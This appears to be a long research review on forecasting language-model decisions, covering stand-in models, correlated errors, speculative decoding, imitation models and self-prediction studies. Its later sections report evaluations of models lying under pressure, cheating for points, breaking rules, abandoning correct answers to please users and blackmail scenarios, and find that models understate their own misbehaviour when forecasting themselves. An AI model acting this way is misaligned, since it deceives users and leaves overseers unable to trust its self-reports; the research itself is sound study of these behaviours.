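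The size of the stakes can affect a model's choices even when, in game theory, it should make no difference. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about payoffs should behave the same way at every scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 37 and 45 percent of the time, but Grok 4.20 ranged from 27 to 91 percent. Someone who had seen Grok only at the scale where it cooperated least would forecast "defect", which would be right 73 percent of the time at that scale but only 9 percent of the time at the scale where it cooperated most.

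The effect of a prompt can depend on the stakes. Han and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When some payoffs exceeded one, it cooperated 21 points more often with the cooperative prompt than with the selfish one. At the two smallest scales, where payoffs were fractional, it cooperated 22 points less often with the cooperative prompt. The largest shifts came at these two scales, and going from ordinary to very large stakes had no consistent effect. A seller who moves from $75 bicycles to $7,500 cars may therefore see less change than Grok's range suggests, but should test the old forecasts on the new goods before relying on them.

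### Targets that learn

A record of past choices can become out of date if the target learns as it plays. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) studied this in *Beyond Successful Play*, using language models to predict a target's moves in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. The targets were learning algorithms rather than language models, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each next move and could compare the forecasts with it.

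After fine-tuning for the task, Qwen2.5-7B had a typical error of about 11 percentage points when its prompt stated the opponent's type and settings, and about 23 points when the prompt gave only the history of play. Further training on examples that often left out the type and settings reduced the average squared error of forecasts from history alone by about a third, though forecasts for the simplest learner got worse.

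GPT-5.4 also had trouble inferring what a learning opponent currently expected. When Xie and colleagues supplied that expectation directly, GPT-5.4's typical forecasting error on 54 decisions fell from about 21 points to 12. Asking GPT-5.4 to state an estimate of the expectation first did not reliably improve its forecasts. The sample was small, but the result fits the Qwen experiment, where the main difficulty was also inferring the opponent's state from its moves.

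Language models can adapt during a game too. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models came close to the best possible win rate against many bots as the rounds went by. Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed how many steps ahead it reasoned depending on how sophisticated its opponent was. The first 50 rounds of such a game may therefore be of little use for predicting the next 50. If the seller acts on the forecasts, for example by holding firm at prices the buyer usually accepts, the buyer may learn from that too.

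### When there are no comparable agents on record

The value of other agents' records is clearest when the target has no history. In negotiation at K = 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given only the current game and had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. TabPFN with the observer also used records from the 13 known agents and reached 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the observer. Shapira and colleagues list the need for a relevant source population as a limitation of their method.

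Records of human bargaining may be a poor substitute for records of the model's own choices. Wang and colleagues took the program that best described human rock-paper-scissors players and refitted its numerical settings to each language model. It still predicted each model's moves less well than the program they had found for that model. Records from other language models can also mislead. Han and colleagues tested five models, and in six of the ten pairs the models' responses to payoff size were negatively correlated, so an average over the five described none of them well.

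Shapira and colleagues note that marketplace logs are rarely public. A large seller, or a platform that hosts thousands of trades between agents, could build the kind of record they used, but someone selling one folding bike would have to buy the forecast or do without it.

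## Using another model as a stand-in

A seller with no record of the buying agent can put the $65 offer to a different language model and see what it does. A stand-in model is a different model, usually a smaller one, whose choices serve as forecasts of the target's. (The observer in the bargaining tests was not a stand-in in this sense, because the researchers discarded its choice.)

Language models are similar enough that one can sometimes stand in for another. Developers train them on overlapping text, much of it from the public internet, and adjust them with similar methods, such as rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Developers also train some models on other models' answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a common procedure where a developer collects a large model's answers to many prompts and fine-tunes a smaller model on them.

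A predictor can run a smaller model from the same family as the target, such as Claude Haiku for Claude Opus, or a model of similar strength from another developer. It can also train a small model to imitate the target's recorded choices. The first two options need no data about the target, but the third may need tens of thousands of recorded decisions.

### How often two models choose alike

Two accurate models will agree on most test questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if each model picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options,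 the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

In the HuggingFace data, two models agreed on errors about 7 points more often if they shared a developer and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. In the Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 14 points more often than two average models. More accurate models may therefore be better stand-ins for each other than these averages suggest.

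Predicting a model's decisions includes predicting its correct answers as well as its errors. Suppose the target and the stand-in each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that both are right on 72 and both wrong on 12. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 12, the stand-in correctly predicts about 79 of the target's 100 answers. Someone with the answer key could get 80 by always predicting the correct answer.

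Evidence from questions without a right answer is more relevant to the bicycle deal. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower, 50 times for each of 12 topics. In some versions, they told the model that another player was also answering and that it would be rewarded for either matching or avoiding that player's answer. They also asked 301 people the questions.

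| Instruction | Two different models agree | Two runs of one model agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 37% | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 53% | 72% | 31% |
| Avoid the other player's answer | 9% | 27% | 4% |

The rate at which two runs of one model agree is also the accuracy of predicting its answer with an independent rerun. With no reward at stake, rival models averaged about two-thirds of that accuracy, but results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer in two runs 89 percent of the time, so a single recorded answer would have predicted its next one far better than a typical rival could.

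Another model is also a less reliable stand-in than the target model itself for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Models from the same family were not clearly closer to each other than to the rest, so a stand-in from the same family isn't always the better choice.

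A rival model can still predict a model's decisions better than a person can. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.76 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with the human consensus was 0.52 to 0.60.

### Correcting for chance

How much of this agreement is specific to a pair of models depends on what one would expect from unrelated models. The simplest baseline uses only their accuracies. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share

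p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the questions. For two models with 80 percent accuracy, that is 68 percent. But this baseline treats all questions as equally hard. If both models succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will exceed it without having anything else in common.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the baseline. They estimated the probability that a model handles an item correctly as

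Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline also allows for wrong options that tempt many models. On the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

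That doesn't settle whether the models are alike, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement disappeared because the method attributed their shared mistakes to question difficulty. It returned as they added other companies' models. For someone predicting a model's decisions, the cause of the agreement matters mainly when choosing a stand-in. If nearly every model picks the same wrong option because of the question itself, any model that takes little compute to run will do. If the agreement comes from shared training, a model from the same family should be better.

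Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a different baseline. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten benchmarks. For every pair, they took all the pairings of answers in which at least one model was wrong, and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. The expected share combines the two models' error rates with how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. The corrected score is

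κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose each model is wrong 30 percent of the time. At least one is wrong in 51 percent of pairings, and both are wrong in 9 percent if their errors are independent. If the other models' wrong answers coincide half the time, the two models should give the same wrong answer in 0.5 × 9/51, or about 9 percent, of the pairings where at least one is wrong. An observed share of 22 percent then gives a κ of 0.14, close to the average that Tieman and Markou found. Some of that excess may arise because some questions are harder than others, since the baseline assumes that the two models' errors are independent.

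Models can also agree because they favour the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that such preferences were the largest shared pattern among 24 models beyond overall skill, although this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* controlled for letter preferences by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves its favourite letters. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 shared errors (67 percent), as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 (71 percent) and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50 percent). With shuffled answers, the agreement rates were 31, 38 and 27 percent. With so few questions, the excess for Opus could still be due to chance.

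Some high correlations are hard to interpret without a baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in forecasting 568 events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts correlates their errors. If 40 percent of events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have errors correlated at about 0.86.

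### What a smaller sibling can predict

A small model can help predict how training data will affect a larger one, even when the small model is bad at the task. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. They then compared the models' losses, which are higher when a model gives the correct text a lower probability. Training sets that lowered a small model's loss on a test generally lowered the largest model's loss too. This held on HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of everyday reasoning, even where the small models chose answers no better than chance.

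The relationship was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, when the small model had only 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computing power than the largest model. On individual examples, the losses moved together for most of HellaSwag but less closely for SQuAD. All these correlations are across training sets, so they help to forecast how new training data would change a large model's behaviour on an example, but they aren't evidence that a small model can predict which option a given large model will choose.

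*Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well sibling models predict agents' actions. The agents ran on two Qwen models, each with 4 billion parameters, and either searched for information or handled airline customers' requests. Just before each tool call, such as a search or a database request, a smaller Qwen model received the same conversation and guessed the call. The siblings matched between 4 and 33 percent of calls, depending on the task and the model, and the larger sibling always did better. When the target models guessed at the same point without their usual reasoning, they matched 25 to 44 percent.

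These scores probably understate how often the sibling predicted the decision. A match required the same tool and identical arguments, so a search for "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list" would not match one for "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s". In *Speculative Actions* (2025), the source of that example, a cheap model allowed three guesses matched up to 46 percent of calls. Stronger stand-ins often scored lower because they worded their searches more elaborately. Predicting only whether the agent will search again or answer the customer is easier.

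The best stand-in can also depend on the type of action. *DualSpec* (2026) studied research agents that either search the web or open a page. A small model that reasoned first matched the target's searches better than a large model without reasoning, but the large model better matched the target's choice of which page to open. The target reasoned longer before searching than before opening a page.

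### Predicting the target token by token

Operators of large models already use stand-ins widely to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token, then the small model drafts again. This saves time because the large model would otherwise need a separate pass to write each token. The share of drafted tokens that the large model accepts measures how well the small model predicts it.

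*AngelSpec* (2026) reports acceptance rates on seven tests of mathematics, code and chat. Under greedy decoding, the target accepted the first drafted token 81 percent of the time, the first two 65 percent and all three 52 percent. Once it had accepted one drafted token, it therefore accepted the next about 80 percent of the time. Before the drafter was trained on the target's own outputs, the target accepted all three tokens only 27 percent of the time.

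With sampling, an acceptance rate is not the chance of guessing the next token. The target accepts a drafted token i with probability min(1, p(i)/s(i)), where p is the target's probability and s the stand-in's. The average acceptance rate is then

Σ min(p(i), s(i))

which measures how far the two sets of probabilities overlap. If both models gave the four actions in the customer-support example probabilities of 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, the target would accept every draft. Yet two independent draws from those probabilities would match only 47 percent of the time.

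Even good token prediction rarely reproduces a whole message. At 80 percent acceptance per token, the chance that a 200-token draft needs no correction is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰. At 99 percent, it is only 13 percent. The draft may still contain the same decision as the model's message, just as the cowboy's acceptance and a plainer one would both have sold the bike.

The target tends to reject drafts where it is unsure. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found that the target's probabilities were more concentrated on the tokens it accepted than at the positions where it stopped. But Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, found only a weak correlation between uncertainty and acceptance. Of four kinds of task, chat had both the highest uncertainty and the highest acceptance rate. A predictor can check the link for its own case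 without running the target again, because stored outputs of the target are enough to estimate the acceptance rates of many stand-ins (*Super Apriel*, 2026).

### Training a model to imitate the target

An imitation model is trained on the target's own decisions, so it can pick up patterns that related and competing models lack. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation model built for traders in a simulated stock market. A DeepSeek model played 200 traders for 102 days. Each trader read news and prices, wrote an analysis for the day, and then decided in each of five rounds whether to buy or sell.

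Niu and colleagues converted the traders' texts into lists of numbers and trained a network with 13 million parameters on 86 days of the record. The network learned to produce the numbers for each stage of the process, including the analysis, as well as the final choice. Training took about 28 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The finished model writes no text and takes 0.14 milliseconds per decision when it handles many at once.

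They tested it on ten other days and also replayed the target 20 times on each trader's first decision of the day. The scores for those first decisions are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on purchases and the accuracy on sales. Always forecasting "buy" would therefore score 0.5.

| Information available | Imitation model | One fresh replay of the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target's written analysis for that day | 0.91 | 0.94 |
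| Only what the target saw before writing it | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Most of the uncertainty lay in the analysis the target wrote before trading. The trade was easy to predict from that analysis, but an outsider usually has to make the forecast before the target writes it. A single replay can be less accurate than the best possible forecast, so an agreement rate of 0.79 between runs is compatible with a noise ceiling anywhere from 0.79 to about 0.88, depending on how the randomness is spread over the decisions. The imitation model was therefore between 6 and 15 points below the ceiling.

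The forecasts take little compute, but training the imitation model requires a record of the original simulation, which took 203,100 calls to language models. The imitation model was trained on data from all 200 traders, including their private analyses, which a seller in a marketplace would not have. The result comes from one run of one simulated market, so it is hard to say how well the method would work for a negotiating agent.

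Close imitation is generally difficult. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never fully agreed with their teachers, even when both had the same architecture. Accuracy on the task is also a poor substitute for agreement. Earlier work reviewed in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that a student can be accurate without agreeing closely with its teacher. Training examples collected by querying the target should cover many kinds of prompt. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that selecting prompts solely by whether student and teacher disagreed on them was not enough.

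### Averages and single choices

Small models often forecast averages well, which can make them look better at forecasting individual choices than they are. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models by how well they predicted the tokens of solutions written by stronger models. On tests that weren't used to build the method, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by actual scores. In another experiment, they used small models to rank 25 training sets for a billion-parameter model, with about a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for direct evaluation.

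Neither result shows which questions a model will get right. If a stand-in accepts 50 of 100 offers and the target accepts the other 50, the stand-in predicts the acceptance rate exactly but gets every decision wrong. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly may have anywhere from 40 to 70 correct answers in common. A stand-in therefore needs testing on individual decisions before anyone uses it to predict them.

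### Where stand-ins fail

Long reasoning can turn small differences into different decisions. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two models from DeepSeek's R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Given the large model's text so far, the small model would have written a different next token at only 11 percent of positions, and fewer than half of those differences changed the meaning. But when each model worked alone, their final answers differed on 45 percent of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition.

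When the small model writes on its own, it builds on its earlier deviations from the large model, whereas in the token comparison it always continued from the large model's text. In mathematics, differences that changed the meaning occurred about once every 36 tokens, so a reasoning chain of several thousand tokens contains many of them, though not all will change the answer.

Stand-ins can also fail where a developer's particular training determines the choice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used clinical decisions to infer how much weight different models gave to competing values. The leading models differed from one another about as much as physicians did. A rival developer's model could therefore be as unreliable for predicting a model's choice as one doctor is for predicting another's, even if both models have the same medical knowledge. Models from the same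 developer can also differ, as did the two versions of Claude Opus with very different standards for accepting papers.

A hidden prompt is a problem for every kind of stand-in. Tieman and Markou recommend comparing whole agents, including their instructions, memory and tools, instead of the models alone. If the buyer's owner has set a limit of $60, a stand-in without that limit may wrongly accept $65 every time. The seller can try several plausible prompts and average the results. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be $60, $70 or $100, and the stand-in accepts $65 in 0, 60 and 90 percent of runs under those limits, respectively. The forecast is then a 50 percent chance of a sale. Finding out the limit would improve this forecast more than using a better stand-in would.

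## Asking the model what it would do

A seller with access to the model behind the buying agent can ask that model directly instead of using a stand-in. The seller describes the negotiation over the folding bike and asks whether the model would accept $65. The answer is a self-prediction, a model's forecast of what it would do in a described case.

When asking the model, the seller can describe the situation in general terms or include the exact messages. The seller can ask about "you", a named model, or capable AI agents in general. The seller can ask for a rate, such as how many of 100 offers like this the model would accept, or show two offers and ask which one the model would be more likely to accept. A comparison ranks the offers but doesn't give the chance that the model would accept either one.

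The seller also decides whether the model may reason before it answers. A model that reasons can act out the whole negotiation and report how it ended, which is close to a full run and may take as much computation. Asking "What would you reply to this message?" has a similar effect, because the model can answer by writing the reply.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) set up the test that most later work builds on. They recorded a model's answer to a prompt at temperature zero. In a separate conversation, they showed the model the same prompt and asked about one property of the answer it would give, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without reasoning first.

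Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as the base-rate forecast for each type of question. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets not used in training. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. It beat the base-rate forecast on some properties of its answers but not on others, such as the third word.

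GPT-4o might have learned from the training examples only what any observer could. To check this, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. The researchers took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Llama may work out part of its answer internally and report a property of that answer without writing the answer down.

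In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a trained model further to change its behaviour, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions changed to reflect the new behaviour, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

With these models, the method failed on tasks that depend on a long output, such as writing a story. This limits how much money it can save, because a forecast saves the most when the full run is long. If the full answer is one number, running the model on the original prompt costs about as much as asking for the forecast.

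### The dispute over privileged access

A model resembles itself more closely than any other model does, which could explain some of Llama's advantage over GPT-4o. A near-copy of Llama might have done just as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this similarity. It compares a model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities the model assigns to the text itself. The answers count as introspection only if they predict those probabilities better than another model with nearly identical internal knowledge would. In models without special training, the answers did not meet that standard.

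*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found a similar result with a different task, judging whether a text was generated at a high or low temperature. Models judged their own texts no better than other models did, and neither did better than random guessing. The paper leaves open that larger models could do better with fine-tuning, as Binder's experiments suggest.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input could often predict the labels just as well. In one test with three possible labels, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Gemma 3 27B itself. In another test, Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the input,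 and the model's accuracy fell almost to the base rate.

Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's result can show privileged access, but they think introspection also requires a separate representation of the model's internal state. A model can simulate its own answer without having one. This requirement does not matter to someone who only wants a forecast, because a simulated answer would serve just as well.

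Researchers have also tested whether models can report their current internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude models while they were running. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues found that four other models often confused this kind of change with an unusual prompt. A model that reliably passed this test might still be unable to predict its decision about a $65 bicycle.

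### Explanations and changed prompts

A predictor can also ask the model to explain a decision it has already made, and use the explanation to predict the next one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this with 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models saw each answer and predicted the original model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two details. Reading the original model's explanation raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model being explained. That was 11 to 37 percent of the largest possible gain.

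Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped almost as much as the model's own, achieving 28 to 33 percent of the possible gain compared with 30 to 36 percent. The model's own explanations had an advantage in all five model families. Some of that advantage may come from the model's access to its own reasoning chain, although the Gemma models, which don't produce one, also showed a small advantage.

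A seller could run the model on the $65 offer, ask it to explain its choice, and use the explanation to predict how it would respond to $68. This takes one full run, but the same explanation can inform several forecasts. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was avoiding active intervention, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

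Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked models to predict how a change to the prompt would affect their own behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers when two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected thousands of such cases and trained two models on them to predict whether a given edit would make a large difference.

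Training helped even on a type of prompt that the training data did not target. In one test, a user added an opinion to a question, and the model had to predict whether removing the opinion would change its answer. The correct response was "yes" in half of the cases. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes" and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered "no". After training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 82 percent of the changes and wrongly predicted a change in 9 percent of the other cases.

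Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that this skill relied on privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with examples of Llama's behaviour. In both cases, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself.

### Why the tests disagree

The main experiments asked for different forecasts and compared the model with different rivals.

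| What the predictor forecasts | Comparison | Advantage of the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one short answer, after training | GPT-4o, trained on the same kind of examples | 17 percentage points for Llama 70B |
| The answer to a similar question, using an explanation | An explanation by another model | 2 to 4 percent of the possible gain |
| Whether an edit to the prompt changes behaviour, after training | A model of similar size, trained on the same examples | None found |

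The choice of rival affects the result, because a poor imitator makes any self-prediction look good. The amount of training may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model first has to learn how the target generally behaves, and that any private information might help only after that. On a broad task, 23,944 examples may be too few. They also note that an earlier experiment with the same two models found privileged access on the narrower task of predicting the effect of a planted hint. Binder and colleagues found none on such a task with other models, so the effect may be fragile.

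The type of forecast seems to matter most. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated Binder's training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. The base-rate forecast scored 43.2 percent, so the model's lead over it grew from less than three points to about 30. But the same training hardly affected the model's forecasts of how often it would behave in a certain way across many situations. Their average correlation with its measured behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19.

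As a possible explanation, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a property of the next answer may already be present in the activations while the model processes the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A rate over hundreds of situations isn't stored in that computation. The hypothesis would need a direct test on activations.

### Forecasting general tendencies

Most of *Strangers to Themselves* is about such rates in models without this special training. Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking company rules, cheating for points and treating people differently by age, sex or race. They tested twelve models: six small and medium-sized ones, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

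One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The researchers then asked the model in how many out of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered zero for every subject. The researchers scored each forecasting method by the correlation between the forecast and measured rates, and gave a score of zero to forecasts that never varied. They dropped cases where measurement noise was too large for the score to be useful.

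The table shows most of the fifteen methods, with correlations averaged over models and evaluations.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Describe the situation and ask about "you" | 0.04 |
| Describe the situation and ask about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Ask the model in which of two situations it is more likely to act | 0.22 |
| Show the model its own rates in other situations | 0.19 |
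| Show those rates to Claude Sonnet 4 instead | 0.28 |
| Show the exact test items and ask about "you" | 0.24 |
| Show the exact items and ask about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average other models' answers about themselves on the exact items | 0.35 |
| Test the model on newly written scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| Average other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Detailed information improved the forecasts, but asking about "you" did not. When the models were shown the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was small enough to be due to chance. The models also predicted themselves from their own records no better than they predicted other models from those models' records.

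Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's forecasts described that model in particular by comparing them with its own behaviour and with that of the other models. If the forecasts reflected tendencies specific to the model, they should have fitted its own behaviour much better, but the correlations were 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models. They also removed every "you" from the questions, except in the test items themselves, in case the word was prompting the model to simulate itself. Asking about agents in general still worked as well as asking about the model.

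After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, the target's forecasts from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour. Plain self-reports added nothing measurable. Someone who already has results from other models can therefore predict the target slightly better by also asking it about the exact case.

The average of other models is a good guide only where models behave alike. Its correlation was 0.89 for cheating for points and −0.09 for breaking an airline's rules. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation belongs to the individual model as

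1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the noise ceiling, expressed as a correlation. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56 percent. It ranged from about 4 percent for getting test questions right to about 97 percent for agents following rules. Self-knowledge would be most valuable in the airline test, where other models are no guide, but even with the exact opening of each task the models' forecasts of their own rule-breaking had a correlation of only 0.11.

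These scores measure the ranking of situations, so they can't be converted into a percentage of correct accept-or-reject forecasts. Most of the evaluations also concern misconduct or mistakes, and a model's answers may reveal more about an ordinary choice, such as how much it would pay for a bicycle.

### The flattering bias

The models understated their own bad behaviour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, forecasts about "you" were 15 percentage points lower than forecasts about AI agents in general when the question gave only a description, and nine points lower when it gave the exact items. On the test of accuracy, where a high rate is good, forecasts about "you" were higher.

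Models seem to give different kinds of answer to the two questions. When a model is asked what it would do, it often states a rule ("I would not") and gives a rate of exactly zero. When asked about agents in general, the same model estimates how often such a thing happens. The researchers compared answers on the same items and found that 27 percent of the pairs had zero for "you" and a higher number for agents in general, while 3 percent had the reverse.

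More detail about what the test measured could lower a model's forecast of its own misbehaviour. One Gemini model forecast an average cheating rate of 75 percent from a general description, but zero when the question described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points. On some questions about giving in to users, certain models even forecast the most resistance where they gave in most. A predictor with a few recorded decisions can detect such a reversal and invert the forecasts.

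Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the model the exact case and asking about a generic agent rather than "you". The average forecast was two percentage points below the measured rate with the generic question and nine points below with the same question about "you". The typical error was almost the same, at 24 and 23 points, so the generic question removes most of the average underestimate but doesn't make individual forecasts more accurate.

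The flattering answer is less obvious for the bicycle. A model might say it would refuse $65, which would make it look like a shrewd buyer, or say it would accept, which would make it look reasonable. Comparing its answers with a few real decisions would show which way the answers are biased.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. On the four evaluations that suited all the models, the frontier models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. With the exact items, the frontier models averaged 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32. The frontier models' forecasts fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour.

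Turning on a low level of reasoning improved forecasts from exact items for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not for Claude Sonnet 5. For the two models that improved, forecasts from questions about agents in general improved at least as much, which suggests that reasoning helped them analyse the situation rather than themselves. Reasoning also changed some of the behaviour the models had to forecast.

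### What the answers cost

An appendix to *Strangers to Themselves* gives formulas for the number of model calls each method needs. The table below applies them to a test with 23 subjects, assuming ten repeats wherever the number of repeats isn't fixed.

| Method | Calls to the target | Calls to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-report | 230 | 0 |
| Forecasts for 20 exact items per subject | 460 | 0 |
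| Another model reads the target's record | 0 | 230 |
| 50 new test conversations per subject | 1,150 to 5,750 | 1,173 |
| Average of other models' behaviour | 0 | 0 |

Methods differ in how much computation each call takes, as well as in how many calls they need. A self-report is a short question answered with a number, while a test conversation contains up to five full replies and needs a second model to judge it. Test conversations took the most computation of any method in the main comparison, but their average correlation was only 0.14. Their best result was 0.56, on an evaluation that placed agents in extreme conflicts, such as a chance to blackmail someone.

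The average of other models required no new calls because the researchers had already measured those models. Someone starting from scratch would have to measure them first. With 20 questions per subject and a second message whenever the first answer was correct, this would take 460 to 920 calls per model, even without repeats.

Asking the model saves little computation when the behaviour is a short answer, but it can save a lot with agents. In the airline test, measuring the rate for one task took eight conversations of up to 40 steps each, or as many as 320 calls to the agent, while a forecast from the opening of the task took one call. The low correlation on that test shows how much accuracy can be lost this way, since the model had to guess the rest of a long conversation from its beginning.

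### Training moves the target

Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. The training examples come from the model before fine-tuning, so its forecasts may fit that earlier version rather than the current one. Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift of this kind, so they trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of the fine-tuned Llama, the model it had to predict.

Blandfort and Pawar measured the problem with yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour. They worded some questions so that "yes" affirms the behaviour and others so that "no" does. A model that tends to say "yes" regardless will affirm the behaviour more often with the first wording, and the size of this gap differs between models. After training on its own record, Llama 3.3 70B predicted its gaps on new topics with a correlation of 0.93, up from 0.46, but the training also changed the gaps by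 an average of 27 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B's gaps changed by only five points, and its correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

The shift matters to someone who trains a copy of a model to forecast the original. The trained Llama's forecasts correlated at only 0.74 with the original Llama's behaviour, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. They were still better than the untrained Llama's forecasts, but a test on the trained copy alone would overstate the method's accuracy.

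Anyone who trains the deployed model itself has to measure its behaviour again afterwards. If it has changed, the old examples are out of date, and a second round of training may change it again. Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict, as in *Self-CTRL*. After Gemma's training, the correlation for its plain self-reports on treating people differently rose by 0.41, but the correlation for the average of other models, which involves no self-report, also rose, by 0.12.

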